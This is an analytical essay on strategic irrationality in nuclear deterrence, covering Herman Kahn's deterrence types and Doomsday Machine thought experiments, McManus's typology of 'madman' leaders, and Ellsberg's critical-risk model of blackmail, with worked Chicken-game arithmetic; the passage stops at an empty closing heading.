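# Strategic irrationality in deterrence: Herman Kahn's arguments and whether seeming irrational gives bargaining power

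## Why nuclear threats are hard to believe, and what "irrational" can mean

Strategic irrationality is the idea that a party to a conflict can gain by being irrational or seeming so. Machiavelli recommended simulating madness on occasion, but the idea became a serious topic in the late 1950s, when three Americans applied it to nuclear weapons: Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation; Thomas Schelling, an economist; and Daniel Ellsberg, who gave a lecture in Boston in March 1959 called "The Political Uses of Madness". Richard Nixon's cruder version is better known. He reportedly wanted the North Vietnamese to think he was so obsessed with communism that nobody could restrain him, and he called this his "Madman Theory" (Roseanne McManus, *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, 2019). The name now covers the general claim that leaders coerce opponents more successfully when they seem mentally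 unstable or extreme.

### The trouble with a ruinous threat

Deterrence means using a threat to stop someone from doing something, while compellence means using one to make someone do something or undo what they have done. A government is practising deterrence if it threatens to bomb its neighbour should the neighbour's army cross the border. It is practising compellence if the army has already crossed and it threatens to bomb until the army withdraws.

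Both work only through what the target believes. The target must think that defiance is likely to bring punishment. A threat's credibility is how likely the target thinks the threatener is to carry it out. The target must also think that compliance will bring safety, which is easier to forget. In Schelling's example, which McManus quotes, "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it comes with an unspoken promise not to shoot a person who stops.

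In the early Cold War, the United States seemed to have ample credibility. On 12 January 1954, John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, told the Council on Foreign Relations in New York that local defences alone could not contain Soviet land power. The administration would depend instead on a great capacity to "retaliate instantly by means and at places of our choosing", as quoted in TIME's *The New Focus* (1954). Much of the motive was financial, since nuclear weapons cost less than armies stationed all around the Soviet bloc. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Massive Retaliation* quotes Dulles's warning that permanent military spending on a vast scale would end in "practical bankruptcy". Dulles never mentioned nuclear weapons directly, but the policy became known as massive retaliation, and people took it to mean that even a small attack might bring a nuclear reply.

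Dulles's promise was unclear from the start. TIME's *Emphasis on Capacity* reports that when journalists pressed him, he denied having said that the United States would retaliate instantly and said the essential thing was to be able to. In March, *Observations on Massive Retaliation* (1954), a text in Teaching American History's collection, reported that Eisenhower called the doctrine nothing new while Dulles still maintained that it was new. The vagueness did less harm than one might expect. The Bulwark's *‘Madman Theory’ Confronts a Real Madman* argues that the threat was believable because Harry Truman had used atomic bombs on Japan less than ten years before and because of Eisenhower's reputation from the Second World War.

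American threats of nuclear retaliation became harder to believe as the Soviet Union gained the ability to destroy American cities. It tested an atomic bomb in 1949, both countries had hydrogen bombs by 1955, and in 1957 Soviet engineers flew the first intercontinental missile. Suppose, using invented numbers, that losing a small ally would be a loss of 5 for the United States, and that a nuclear war against an opponent who cannot reply would be a loss of 3. If the Soviet Union attacks the ally and retaliation would save it, retaliation is the better choice, and Soviet leaders can work that out beforehand. If the Soviet Union can destroy American cities, however, the loss from war might be 1,000, and retaliating would mean accepting that loss to avoid a loss of 5. The president still has good reason to make the threat but no reason to carry it out once it has failed, and Soviet leaders can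 work that out too.

Kahn argued in 1960 that the threat of an American first strike could not credibly deter minor aggression, because even a very successful strike would leave the United States open to terrible retaliation. Bernard Brodie, another RAND strategist, had written a year earlier that planners would in practice always choose a limited response to an attack that was less than total.

Brodie and his employer, RAND, had been thinking about this for most of the decade. RAND, in Santa Monica, California, grew out of the teams of scientists who had advised the armed forces during the Second World War. According to American Heritage's *Scientists At War*, General Henry Arnold provided ten million dollars to keep such people at work in peacetime, at first inside the Douglas Aircraft Company, and RAND became an independent nonprofit corporation in May 1948, under contract to the Air Force.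 Its mathematicians took up game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and RAND hired economists and social scientists partly to work out what the players in these games wanted. In December 1951 four of its analysts, including Brodie, began a secret study of the hydrogen bomb, which nobody had yet tested at full scale. They laid circles of damage over maps and found that 55 bombs of twenty megatons each would wipe out the fifty largest Soviet cities and kill 35 million people. Brodie concluded that "national objectives cannot be consonant with national suicide".

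If that is right, a government has two ways to deal with its hollow threats. It can make smaller threats that it would be willing to carry out, which was roughly the policy of "flexible response" that John F. Kennedy introduced after 1961. Or it can try to change what the opponent believes about the leader making the threat, because a threat that no sane leader would carry out may still frighten people who are unsure that the leader is sane.

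### Chicken, and how little madness it takes

Deterrence theorists usually model the problem as a game called Chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses face. Each wants the other to swerve, and both lose most if neither does. In the table, each pair gives A's payoff first and B's second; only the relative sizes matter.

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
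| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A drives on** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The usual tool for analysing such a table is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only his own. John Nash suggested it in 1951 as a general solution for games, as Myerson notes in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009). Chicken has two equilibria in which the drivers choose without randomising, and in each of them one driver drives on while the other swerves. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which he drives on. The payoffs don't determine which of the two will happen, so the outcome can depend heavily on what the drivers make each other believe.

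In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random. Suppose B drives on with probability *p*. If A swerves, he expects −*p*. If A drives on, he gets +1 when B swerves and −10 when B does not, so he expects (1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 1 − 11*p*. These expected payoffs are equal when *p* is 0.1. Since the game is symmetrical, each driver drives on one time in ten, and they crash one time in a hundred. Each averages −0.1, slightly worse than if both had agreed to swerve.

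Now change the story. A thinks that B is mad with probability *q*. A mad B drives on whatever happens; a sane B swerves. A's sums are the same as before, with *q* in place of *p*:

- at *q* = 0.05, swerving gives −0.05 and driving on gives +0.45, so A drives on;
- at *q* = 0.1, A does equally well either way;
- at *q* = 0.2, swerving gives −0.2 and driving on gives −1.2, so A swerves.

So A only has to think there is more than a 10 percent chance that B is mad. This threshold falls as the crash gets worse. If the loss from a crash is 100 instead of 10, and everything else is unchanged, the threshold is 1 percent; if the loss is 1,000, it is 0.1 percent. I think most of the appeal of strategic irrationality comes from this arithmetic.

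 The destructiveness that makes a sane leader's threat hard to believe also shrinks the amount of doubt about his sanity that will do the work. (The example leaves out that B can do the same sum, and may act mad because of it.)

Ellsberg built his theory of blackmail on a threshold of this kind, which he called the critical risk. *Perfect Deterrence* (Zagare and Kilgour, 2000) calculates a threshold of 0.5 for a version of Chicken in which the payoffs are simply the ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1. This figure is so much higher because the ranks make a crash only one step worse than giving way. Any threshold calculated for a real crisis also depends on how bad the players think the worst outcome is.

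Zagare and Kilgour also object to the game itself. In Chicken both players rank the crash last, so theorists who start from it have assumed much of what they wanted to show, that only an irrational leader or an accident could bring about a nuclear war. The objection has force, because a government that would rather fight than concede already has a believable threat and gains nothing by acting mad. The puzzle exists only where both sides think war is the worst outcome. That is a reasonable assumption, though not a certainty, about most disputes in which both sides have thermonuclear weapons.

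### What people call irrational

In the example, "mad" means only that B keeps driving no matter what A does. Many different kinds of people fit that description, and some of them are rational in the game theorist's sense, which means only that they choose what best serves their goals, given what they believe.

A driver in a game of chicken may have unusual goals. If swerving in front of his friends is worth −20 to him and crashing is worth −10, he does better to drive on, whatever the other driver does. He calculates correctly, and anyone who knows his values can predict him. Ellsberg described such a case, a blackmailer who is "perfectly predictable, consistent, rational" given payoffs that his opponent does not expect.

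Another driver has ordinary goals but reasons badly. He wants to live, but he has persuaded himself that the other car always swerves, and he dismisses all evidence that it might not. He is irrational because of how he treats that evidence. A false belief alone would not make him so, since sensible people are often wrong. Threatening or resisting him is dangerous because he may misread either.

Loss of control is another form of irrationality. An enraged driver may know exactly how bad a crash would be and still fail to turn the wheel. Kahn's best-known illustration, a drunken driver, is partly an example of this. *Why Trump's madman act doesn't work* (Talmadge and Seitz, 2025) distinguishes a leader whose extreme beliefs make him weigh consequences differently from most people from one who cannot weigh them at all.

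Deliberate unpredictability is often mistaken for madness, but it can be rational. In the third equilibrium above, both drivers are rational and choose at random. Talmadge and Seitz quote Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who in April 2025 defended the administration's shifting tariffs as "strategic uncertainty", meaning that the other side should not know where the negotiation would end. Fortune (2026) reports that the White House and others now seem to treat erratic behaviour as an asset. But hiding one's plans is an ordinary bargaining tactic, and it makes a ruinous threat more credible only if the opponent comes to think that the threat might be carried out.

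A binding commitment only looks irrational. Suppose a driver locks his steering wheel so that he can no longer swerve. If the cars collide, his driving on will look insane, but locking the wheel may have been shrewd, because it left the other driver to choose between swerving and crashing. The first driver doesn't need a reputation for madness, as long as the other driver sees the lock. Schelling made commitment the theme of his essay on bargaining, and Zagare and Kilgour describe how deterrence theorists came to advise statesmen to "relinquish the initiative" in this way.

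These differences affect how the target of a threat can respond. The target may be able to appease a leader who has one strange goal, correct one who has misread the facts, or wait for one in a rage to calm down. None of these responses works against a leader who has given up the ability to change course.

### McManus's four types

McManus, a political scientist, starts from a dictionary definition of madness that covers both severe mental illness and "behavior or thinking that is very foolish or dangerous". She finds this too broad, so she sorts cases by how opponents expect a leader to make decisions. She does not use diagnosis, because psychologists who examine the same person often disagree, and because an opponent who expects a leader to attack on impulse will respond in much the same way whatever the medical cause. For her purpose, the madness does not have to be real as long as opponents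 believe it is.

She asks two questions about a leader. Does he calculate rationally from extreme preferences, such as indifference to the cost of war, or does he sometimes depart from weighing consequences altogether, usually out of emotion? And is the madness situational, confined to certain issues or provocations, or dispositional, a lasting part of his character? The answers give four types, and she predicts a different effect on coercion for them:

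| | Extreme preferences | Departs from weighing consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Situational** | Helpful | Potentially helpful |
| **Dispositional** | Harmful | Harmful |

A leader who would accept any loss for one province, but is moderate about everything else, has the most leverage. He is almost certain to carry out his threat over the province, and the opponent can give it up without much fear of further demands. A leader who loses his temper when defied has less leverage, because a resolute opponent may gamble that he will stay calm this time. Lasting madness undermines the promise that conceding will bring safety. A concession to a leader who wants more of everything only strengthens him for the next round, and giving way to one who attacks on a whim may not prevent the attack.

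On this view, whether seeming irrational gives bargaining power depends on the type of irrationality. The table lists McManus's predictions, which she illustrates with four historical cases but does not claim to have proved. Her statistical study, *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2019), found that seeming irrational was mostly harmful, though it may help in crises under certain conditions. The typology also takes the opponent's belief about the leader as given. To get the benefits of the top left cell, a leader has to convince others that he is extreme about one thing and reasonable about the rest, and McManus leaves open whether anyone can do that on purpose.

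## Kahn's argument for seeming irrational, and the limits he put on it

Herman Kahn took up the subject of irrationality because of the problem of hollow threats. He joined RAND in 1948, and while there he advised the Atomic Energy Commission and the federal office for civil defence, according to Times Higher Education's *Prophet of doom who saw hell on earth*. In 1959 he gave about twelve hours of lectures at Princeton, which he turned into *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). The book sold 30,000 copies, as Wohlstetter notes in *Herman Kahn* (2010), a compendium of passages from Kahn's books. Kahn published *Thinking About the Unthinkable* in 1962 and *On Escalation* in 1965. By then he had left RAND and helped to found the Hudson Institute, a research organisation in New York State.

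Kahn's manner made him notorious. He compared tens of millions of deaths with hundreds of millions as if they were items in a budget, and he defended the use of jokes in briefings on nuclear war. In 1965 The New York Review of Books wrote that he already existed in fiction as Dr. Strangelove, the deranged strategist of Stanley Kubrick's film. People who know only this caricature tend to think Kahn championed ideas that he described in order to attack them.

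### Three types of deterrence

Kahn divided deterrence into three types in a RAND paper, *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (1960):

- Type I deters a direct attack on the United States.
- Type II uses the threat of a strategic nuclear strike to deter very provocative acts short of such an attack, for example an invasion of Western Europe.
- Type III deters lesser aggression through limited responses, military or otherwise, that make it unprofitable.

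The Type I threat is the easiest to believe. A country that has just lost its cities has little left to protect, so an attacker can't count on its leaders to hold back. Even then, Kahn did not think retaliation was certain. He wrote in *On Thermonuclear War* that if the president's anger cooled, the president would see that revenge could not undo the damage. But a Soviet leader who relied on this would be risking his country on the president calming down.

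Under Type II deterrence, an American president would have to start a nuclear war while his own cities were still standing. Kahn imagined a new crisis over West Berlin, the Western enclave inside communist East Germany. American diplomats would hint at a violent response if the Russians squeezed the West out, but would be afraid to specify it because nobody would believe any specific threat. The Russians could promise to kill any soldiers and burn any tanks the Americans sent, and could point to the rockets aimed at American cities as a reason for the Americans to go no further. Kahn thought that if the United States would not accept a Soviet retaliatory blow under any provocation, it had in effect signed a nonaggression treaty, with "almost 200,000,000 American hostages" to guarantee its performance.

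Kahn argued that limited responses are not enough on their own, because they stay limited only if a credible strategic threat keeps the enemy from raising the stakes. Two countries that quarrel over something of moderate importance can easily answer each threat with a larger one. He therefore thought that a government without Type II deterrence would find its Type III deterrence unreliable as well.

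He also rejected threatening mutual destruction over lesser matters. Even if a government meant such a threat seriously, he argued, neither its enemies nor its allies would believe it, particularly when the provocation was ambiguous. If they did believe it, the threat would be "too dangerous to be lived with". Unlike a lone driver in a game of Chicken, the United States would be risking its NATO allies as well as itself, so an ally who thought it would start a general war over a minor incident would have reason to fear it.

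### The three machines

A ruinous threat is weak because the person who has to carry it out might not do so, and one remedy is to remove that person. Kahn took this idea to its extreme with three imaginary devices. In *The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards*, Kahn (1960) supposed that ten billion dollars would buy a Doomsday Machine, which could destroy the earth. Its owners would bury it thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer with sensors all over the United States. If five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set it off. An enemy could not hope that the president would back down, because he would not have to choose retaliation. Barring coding errors, Kahn wrote, this would seem to be the "ideal" Type I deterrent.

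The Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine extends the same principle to smaller provocations. The United States would feed world news into the machine's computer and publish a "Soviet Criminal Code" listing everything the Soviet Union must not do. Any violation would end the world. Kahn expected the Soviet Union to rush to build its own machine and write its own code. The two codes would almost certainly clash, since paragraph 1 of each would probably forbid the other side to have a machine. This is an early description of a commitment race, in which each side tries to bind itself first so that the other must adapt. Even a clear American win would not bring safety, because nobody could write unambiguous rules for every minor provocation. The world would be destroyed the first time the two governments read a rule differently.

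The Homicide Pact Machine, which Kahn called the Suicide Pact Machine in the article, is closer to a policy than a device. Each country is ready to destroy the other, and neither buys an effective defence for its own people, so an attack automatically destroys both. Kahn thought NATO had half-intentionally followed such a policy and the United States had come very close to adopting it officially.

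Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident-prone and controllable. He graded the two Doomsday machines himself, but said only that the Homicide Pact had many of the same drawbacks in a milder form. The last column therefore applies these criteria to his description of the pact.

| | Doomsday Machine | Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine | Homicide Pact Machine |
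|---|---|---|---|
| **Frightening** | As much as anything could be | As much as anything could be | Very, though less so for neutral countries |
| **Inexorable** | Yes: hard to destroy, and nobody can lose heart | Yes, for the same reasons | Only if enough weapons survive the attack |
| **Persuasive** | Yes: anyone can understand it | Yes, according to Kahn | For a direct attack, but hardly for less |
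| **Cheap** | Yes, beside existing forces | Yes, beside existing forces | Saves the cost of defences |
| **Non-accident-prone** | Better than missiles and bombers, but still not good enough | Same grade from Kahn, though this is doubtful | No better than the forces on each side |
| **Controllable** | No | No | Very little, if retaliation is automatic |

Kahn based his grade for accidents on the machine's simplicity. A Doomsday Machine has few buttons, so its engineers can see where trouble might arise, whereas a fleet of submarines, bombers and missile sites can go wrong in thousands of ways. That reasoning fits a machine that counts nuclear explosions, but it fits the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine poorly, because a computer that must determine whether a border incident violates a code can get the answer wrong even when its hardware works. Kahn made this point about ambiguity himself but did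 not lower the grade.

An official who applied only the first five tests might well recommend a Doomsday Machine. Kahn rejected it on the sixth because deterrence could still fail, and a failure, he wrote in the book, "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014) reprints an excerpt from the book.

A Doomsday Machine could be more reliable than ordinary deterrence and still have a higher expected death toll. Kahn thought the United States and NATO could reluctantly envisage one or two hundred million deaths if ordinary deterrence failed. If it had a 1 percent chance of failing over some period, a figure invented for this example, and failure killed 200 million people, the expected toll would be 2 million. A Doomsday Machine would kill all of the three billion people then alive if it failed, so its chance of failing would have to be below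 1 in 1,500 for its expected toll to be lower. Kahn believed that people who faced the choice openly would seriously consider a deterrent that worked less well but did less harm when it failed.

Giving leaders a switch for the Doomsday Machine would not have satisfied Kahn either. He doubted that any Western government would spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the world. In two years of briefings, he found that officers and civilian officials rejected the machine almost unanimously. The few people it attracted were mostly scientists and engineers who cared only about making deterrence as effective as possible. Ellsberg recalls that in 1961 Kahn was sure that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had built such a machine or would build one.

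The machines were partly satire. Kahn said he had spent so much time on them to mock some ideas of the day, including extreme forms of "finite deterrence", the doctrine that a modest force able to destroy enemy cities is enough. If a proposed weapon looked good only because its advocates had not considered failure, the Doomsday Machine would look even better by the same standard. He concluded that some proposed weapons were unacceptable or that strategists were talking about them in the wrong way, and very likely both.

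Kahn thought the United States and the Soviet Union had too much to lose to build a doomsday machine, but he took seriously the possibility that a desperate or very ambitious state might build one and use it to bully its neighbours. Such a state could also make its threat believable by doing the damage slowly. Kahn imagined a government that lowered the earth's temperature by five degrees a year through a process that only it could reverse. Because it could stop at any point, the government could prove its resolve without committing suicide.

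### The rationality of irrationality

Kahn discussed the tactic in the same article, in a list of ways a nuclear war might start. He ranked them by his own estimate of their probability and put "rationality of irrationality" second, after accidents and ahead of deliberate calculation, gradual escalation and a war provoked by a third country. He wrote that it can make sense to commit oneself irrevocably to responding to an event in a certain way, even though that response may make no sense once the event has happened.

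Kahn borrowed his illustration from the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had compared the policies of nuclear powers to the game of Chicken. A player who wants to win should commit himself to driving straight on and convince the other player that he has done so. But if the other player still refuses to swerve, carrying out the commitment is irrational. Since both players can reason this way, the game may end in disaster. Kahn distinguished a war that starts this way from one in which two countries want incompatible things so badly that they will accept any risk. In the first kind, neither side thinks the issue is worth a war, and each would have backed down if it had known that the other would not.

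In the better-known version, from *On Escalation*, a "skilful" player gets into his car drunk and throws whisky bottles out of the window so that everyone notices. He wears very dark glasses, so he obviously can't see much. Once the car is moving fast, he throws out the steering wheel too. Kahn wrote that the player has won if his opponent is watching, but has a problem if the opponent is not watching or if both players try the same thing.

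The driver's three props work in different ways. Drinking suggests that he may misjudge the danger or fail to react to it. Dark glasses make a late bluff pointless, because he won't see it. Throwing away the wheel is a binding commitment that a sober driver could make just as well, yet Kahn grouped it with madness. The glasses also have a drawback that Kahn didn't spell out, since a driver who can't see the road can't see whether his opponent has thrown out a wheel too.

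The payoffs for Chicken given earlier, +1 for winning, −1 for swerving alone and −10 for a crash, show how much Kahn's two warnings matter. Suppose A is sure that B will drive on unless he sees A throw his steering wheel out of the window. Swerving gives A −1. If *w* is the probability that B is watching, throwing out the wheel has an expected payoff of *w* − 10(1 − *w*), or 11*w* − 10. This is better than −1 only when *w* is more than 9/11, so A should be at least 82 percent sure that B is watching. If the payoff for a crash is −1,000, he should be 99.8 percent sure. The same calculation applies to the danger that B throws out his own wheel at the same moment. A can accept an 18 percent chance of this when the payoff for a crash is −10, but only a 0.2 percent chance when it is −1,000.

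When the stakes are higher, less doubt about A's sanity is enough to make B swerve, but it is also harder for A to justify throwing away his steering wheel.

Kahn also objected to Chicken as a model of diplomacy because most bargaining offers gains to both sides, who argue about how to divide them. He thought Russell had ignored a main purpose of diplomacy, which is to prevent crises that can end only in the total humiliation of one side. But he did not conclude that a country could refuse to play. He wrote that the less willing a country was to play, the more likely it might be to find itself in such a game, and that "life, liberty, and security" might depend on its willingness.

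### Who used the phrase first

People often credit Schelling with the idea of seeming irrational. Belfer Center's *Schelling helped stop Cold War turning very hot*, for example, credits him with the advice to give up control by adding "some element of randomness or craziness". He and Ellsberg did make parts of the argument before Kahn. Schelling published his essay on bargaining and commitment in 1956, and Ellsberg lectured on the political uses of madness in 1959.

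Kahn's article of autumn 1960 uses "rationality of irrationality" as a heading and as the name of a cause of war. Kahn was careful to credit others there. He cited Russell for Chicken and said that Schelling had coined the label "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack", but he credited nobody with "rationality of irrationality". He evidently thought of it as his own or as common property. That makes him the likelier source of the label, though one of the others in the same small circle could have used it earlier in a lecture or a working paper.

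In *On Escalation* Kahn defined the term as covering tactics or situations in which someone can gain by acting irrationally, or merely because others expect him to. The last part of the definition includes a leader who only seems mad, and even one who does nothing to seem mad but whose opponent fears he might be.

### Threats a sane president could carry out

Kahn preferred to make Type II threats believable by reducing the harm a war would do. Civil defence was central to his plan. The Hoover Institution summarises the main claim of *On Thermonuclear War* with Kahn's phrase "disasters come in very different sizes". If shelters and evacuation could reduce the death toll, a president would have more reason to carry out his threat, and a Soviet leader would have more reason to believe it.

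Kahn imagined a Soviet invasion of Western Europe too large for NATO to stop by limited means. The United States would first evacuate its cities and put its forces on the highest alert, and only then issue an ultimatum. He counted 60 million potential hostages in the fifty largest American cities, and evacuation would take most of them out of danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing Western Europe would do the United States 100 units of harm, and that a nuclear war would do it 150 with people still in the cities but 60 after an evacuation. A sane president would then prefer losing Europe to fighting until the cities were evacuated, when he would prefer to fight. The Soviet leaders could see that the cities were empty.

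This form of commitment doesn't require anyone to act mad, but Kahn did not claim that it was safe. Faced with the ultimatum, the Soviet Union could back down, prolong the crisis in the belief that the Americans were bluffing, or strike first. Kahn admitted that the Soviet leaders might choose wrongly. The plan also depends heavily on how well civil defence would work, and a government that overestimated its protection could issue an ultimatum that led to catastrophe.

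For Berlin, Kahn proposed a threat that did not require nuclear war. If the Russians took the city by force and openly humiliated the United States, he argued, American defence spending would rise to something like 100 billion dollars a year, about twice the existing level, and NATO would become more united. The Russians would gain a city but face a much stronger opponent. Kahn cited the Korean War, which had led to a similar rise in spending. The threat was credible because an angry Congress would probably increase spending without being urged to by strategists.

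Kahn's interest in usable force separated him from strategists who were content with mutual vulnerability. Amadae notes that Schelling sought to defend mutual assured destruction, and cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who grouped Kahn with the proponents of "nuclear utilization", a strategy that treats nuclear weapons as weapons a country might have to use in a war.

In *On Escalation*, Kahn extended the search for believable steps to a whole crisis. He arranged 44 steps on an escalation ladder, from an "ostensible crisis" at the bottom to "spasm or insensate war", in which each side fires everything it has, at the top. He meant the ladder as a list of options and said that a crisis did not have to follow any particular path up it. In a typical confrontation, either side could win by increasing its effort if the other did not match it. He thought that fear of the other side reacting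 or "overreacting" usually restrains both sides more than the drawbacks of the step itself. Kahn's most orderly account of conflict therefore still includes some expectation of irrational conduct.

A country has escalation dominance if it would have the advantage at the levels of violence a conflict might reach, so that its opponent would gain nothing by escalating. In his last book on nuclear strategy, published in 1984, after his death, Kahn set the demanding standard that Soviet leaders must always prefer conciliation to continued conflict and escalation. He thought the United States needed escalation dominance because it had promised to defend Western Europe, and he accepted that this would require much larger forces than destroying Soviet cities would.

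Critics doubted that a real crisis would be so orderly. The Harvard Crimson (1965) complained that Kahn ignored who was fighting whom, where and why, and so removed himself from conflict as it usually exists. *War's Logic* (2021) describes him as arguing "largely in vain" that escalation was a bargaining process with steps along the way. The ladder requires both governments to recognise the same steps, keep control of their forces and believe that the other side can still stop. If a leader convinces his opponent that he is out of control, the opponent will no longer believe that he can stop.

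Kahn noticed a related change when he asked his audiences what the president would do if a Soviet strike destroyed New York City. Around 1960, the overwhelming majority expected a massive response without any attempt to communicate. By 1965 almost nobody did, and most people suggested that the president should use the hot line to Moscow. This is informal evidence from people who had come to hear a talk on nuclear strategy, but it suggests that as people learned about controlled responses, they became less likely to expect blind retaliation. Learning this makes a war easier to stop, but it also makes it harder to keep up a bluff that one would retaliate in uncontrollable rage.

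### Dangerous, but not too dangerous

In the game of chicken, a driver can only swerve or keep going, but a government facing an opponent that seems mad can also attack first. Kahn considered this the main danger of looking "trigger-happy". He wrote in *On Thermonuclear War* that almost all experts on the Soviet Union agreed that the Russians might strike if they thought they were preempting an American attack.

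Suppose the Soviet Union would lose 100 if the United States struck first, 60 if the Soviet Union did, and nothing if neither attacked. If it puts the chance of an American attack at *s*, its expected loss from waiting is 100*s*, so striking first becomes the better choice once *s* is above 0.6. If a surprise attack would destroy most American bombers and missiles, the Soviet loss from striking first might fall to 20, and the threshold to 0.2. An American leader who acts mad to win a concession raises *s*. This does the most harm when his own forces are vulnerable, because a smaller suspicion is then enough to make the opponent attack.

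Kahn's remedy was to protect the forces. A country that can absorb an attack and still retaliate has time to wait, and an enemy that knows this has less reason to hurry. He also wanted the United States to look unlikely to cause a war by accident, and he remarked that most people would not want to live with a nuclear force that was not under reliable control, even a friendly one.

Kahn expected the trouble to come in tense crises. In *A Paradigm for the 1965-1975 Strategic Debate* (1963), he reported that he, Schelling and several colleagues had polled American analysts on how a thermonuclear war was most likely to begin. Most ranked inadvertent war in a very tense crisis first. A leader would also be most tempted to feign madness in that kind of crisis.

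Kahn warned against seeming excessively aggressive, irresponsible or accident-prone, but on the same page of *On Thermonuclear War* he wrote that Americans could not afford to make their enemies feel too safe. Even an enemy who was fairly sure that the United States would not rationally use its weapons, he argued, could not be certain that it would not use them "accidentally, irresponsibly, or in desperation". Elsewhere in the book he suggested that a small risk of utter destruction may deter nations, unlike criminals, better than the certainty of a lesser loss.

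The two pieces of advice are compatible if one separates the doubt that nuclear weapons create by existing from the doubt that a leader creates by his behaviour. Any state with such weapons might use them in a panic, and its enemies know this without a demonstration. Kahn was willing to benefit from that risk, but he did not want the United States to increase it for effect. He gave no rule for telling how much doubt would make an enemy cautious and how much would make him prefer to attack, and nobody in Washington could have measured an enemy's doubt from outside.

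### What Kahn recommended

Kahn believed that the tactic could work. In *Thinking About the Unthinkable* he described a new Hitler, reckless and absolutely determined, who "is crazy or realistically simulates madness". Such a man would have an important edge in negotiation, especially when thermonuclear weapons were involved. He could tell his opponents that one side had to be reasonable and that it would not be his. If they believed him, they would have to give in or accept the possibility of annihilation. In this passage Kahn made no distinction between real madness and a realistic simulation of it.

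Later in the same book he ruled the tactic out for his own country. American nuclear threats had to "look and be both prudent and rational", and the United States could not try to get its way "by looking insane and dauntless". He thought a totalitarian state might be able to do this, but not a democracy in an alliance of democracies. His reason was political, since feigning madness would have clashed with everything else the United States wanted from its allies and its public. In *On Escalation* he added that the public had come to expect coolness and rationality from its leaders in a nuclear crisis.

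According to History News Network, the strategists around Harvard and RAND in the late 1950s recognised, analysed and criticised the irrationality theory. This largely fits Kahn, who rejected madness as an American policy. But he endorsed some of the commitments he put in the same category, including preparations that would make an ultimatum over Europe believable. He wanted the United States to be able to enter a game of Chicken with a good chance of surviving a crash, and to look competent enough that the Soviet Union would prefer an agreement.

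That left others to exploit the advantage of seeming irrational. Kahn worried that the spread of nuclear weapons would create opportunities for paranoiacs, megalomaniacs and fanatics of every kind. Better defences could help a sane government resist a leader who was only pretending to be mad. But Kahn conceded that there was ultimately no acceptable protection against a real psychotic who launched a surprise attack without any rational calculation.

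## Ellsberg and Schelling on madness, risk and commitment

Daniel Ellsberg had already found a way to calculate how mad a leader would have to seem, a figure Kahn never gave. In March 1959, as a Junior Fellow at Harvard, Ellsberg gave a series of public lectures in Boston on "The Art of Coercion". RAND later reprinted the 10 March lecture as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968). Ellsberg treated blackmail and deterrence as the same activity because both use threats to influence someone else's choices.

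### The critical risk

Ellsberg reduced coercion to a game between a victim, who can resist or comply, and a threatener, who can accept the victim's choice or punish it. The victim's payoffs are:

| | Threatener accepts | Threatener punishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim resists** | R | P |
| **Victim complies** | C | Ruled out, if the victim trusts the threatener |

The victim would most like to resist and get away with it, and would rather comply than suffer the punishment, so R is greater than C and C is greater than P. Let *p* be the probability, in the victim's opinion, that resistance will bring punishment. Resisting is then worth (1 − *p*)R + *p*P on average, while complying is worth C. The two are equal when

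*p* = (R − C)/(R − P)

This threshold is Ellsberg's critical risk. R − C is what the victim gives up by complying, and R − P is what he loses if he resists and the threatener punishes him. If he thinks the probability of punishment is above the critical risk, he does better by complying.

Suppose R is 0, C is −20 and P is −100. The critical risk is 20/100, or 20 percent. If the punishment is ten times worse, so that P is −1,000, the critical risk falls to 2 percent. The demand hasn't changed, but a much smaller perceived chance of punishment is now enough to make complying worthwhile.

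A bigger threat doesn't always work better. In both cases the victim gives in when the punishment multiplied by its probability comes to more than 20. Making the punishment ten times worse therefore gains nothing if it also makes the threat ten times less believable, which may well happen if the punishment would ruin the threatener too. Doubt about the threatener's sanity can stop the probability from falling to zero. Suppose a sane threatener would never punish, but the victim thinks there is a 3 percent chance that this one is mad and would punish whatever the consequences. The victim resists when the punishment is 100, since 3 percent is below the critical risk of 20 percent, but complies when it is 1,000.

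The size of the demand also matters. If complying with the larger threat meant losing 60 instead of 20, the critical risk would be 6 percent, and a 3 percent chance of madness would no longer be enough. A blackmailer who relies on a slight doubt about his sanity should therefore keep his demand small.

The threatener can't look up these numbers because they exist only in the victim's mind. Ellsberg concluded that logic alone could not explain successful blackmail, which he called an art.

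### Four ways to make a threat plausible

Suppose the threatener loses 10 if he leaves the victim's defiance unpunished, but 50 if he punishes it. A victim who knows this will expect no punishment. Ellsberg listed four techniques for changing that expectation.

The threatener can bind himself irrevocably to punish the defiance. He can also put up a forfeit, which he loses if he fails to punish. Any forfeit above 40 makes punishing the better choice for him. Schelling (1960) gave an example in *The Strategy of Conflict*. A buyer thinks a house is worth $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that costs him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller can then see that a higher price would leave the buyer worse off than no deal.

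Another technique is to make the victim unsure what would be rational for the threatener. If the victim thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the threatener would really lose 60 by backing down, he must allow for the same chance of punishment. That is above the critical risk of 20 percent in the first example, even though neither side has acted irrationally. Finally, the threatener can appear irrational, or actually be irrational, like Hitler, in which case the victim can't use the losses of 10 and 50 to predict what the threatener will do.

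The victim of a threat can often check whether the threatener has made a binding commitment or would forfeit something by backing down, and a good commitment or forfeit may make punishment for refusal almost certain. Sanity is harder to check, and pretending to be mad may create only a few percent of doubt, which is enough to make the victim comply only when the threatened punishment is vast.

### "The Political Uses of Madness"

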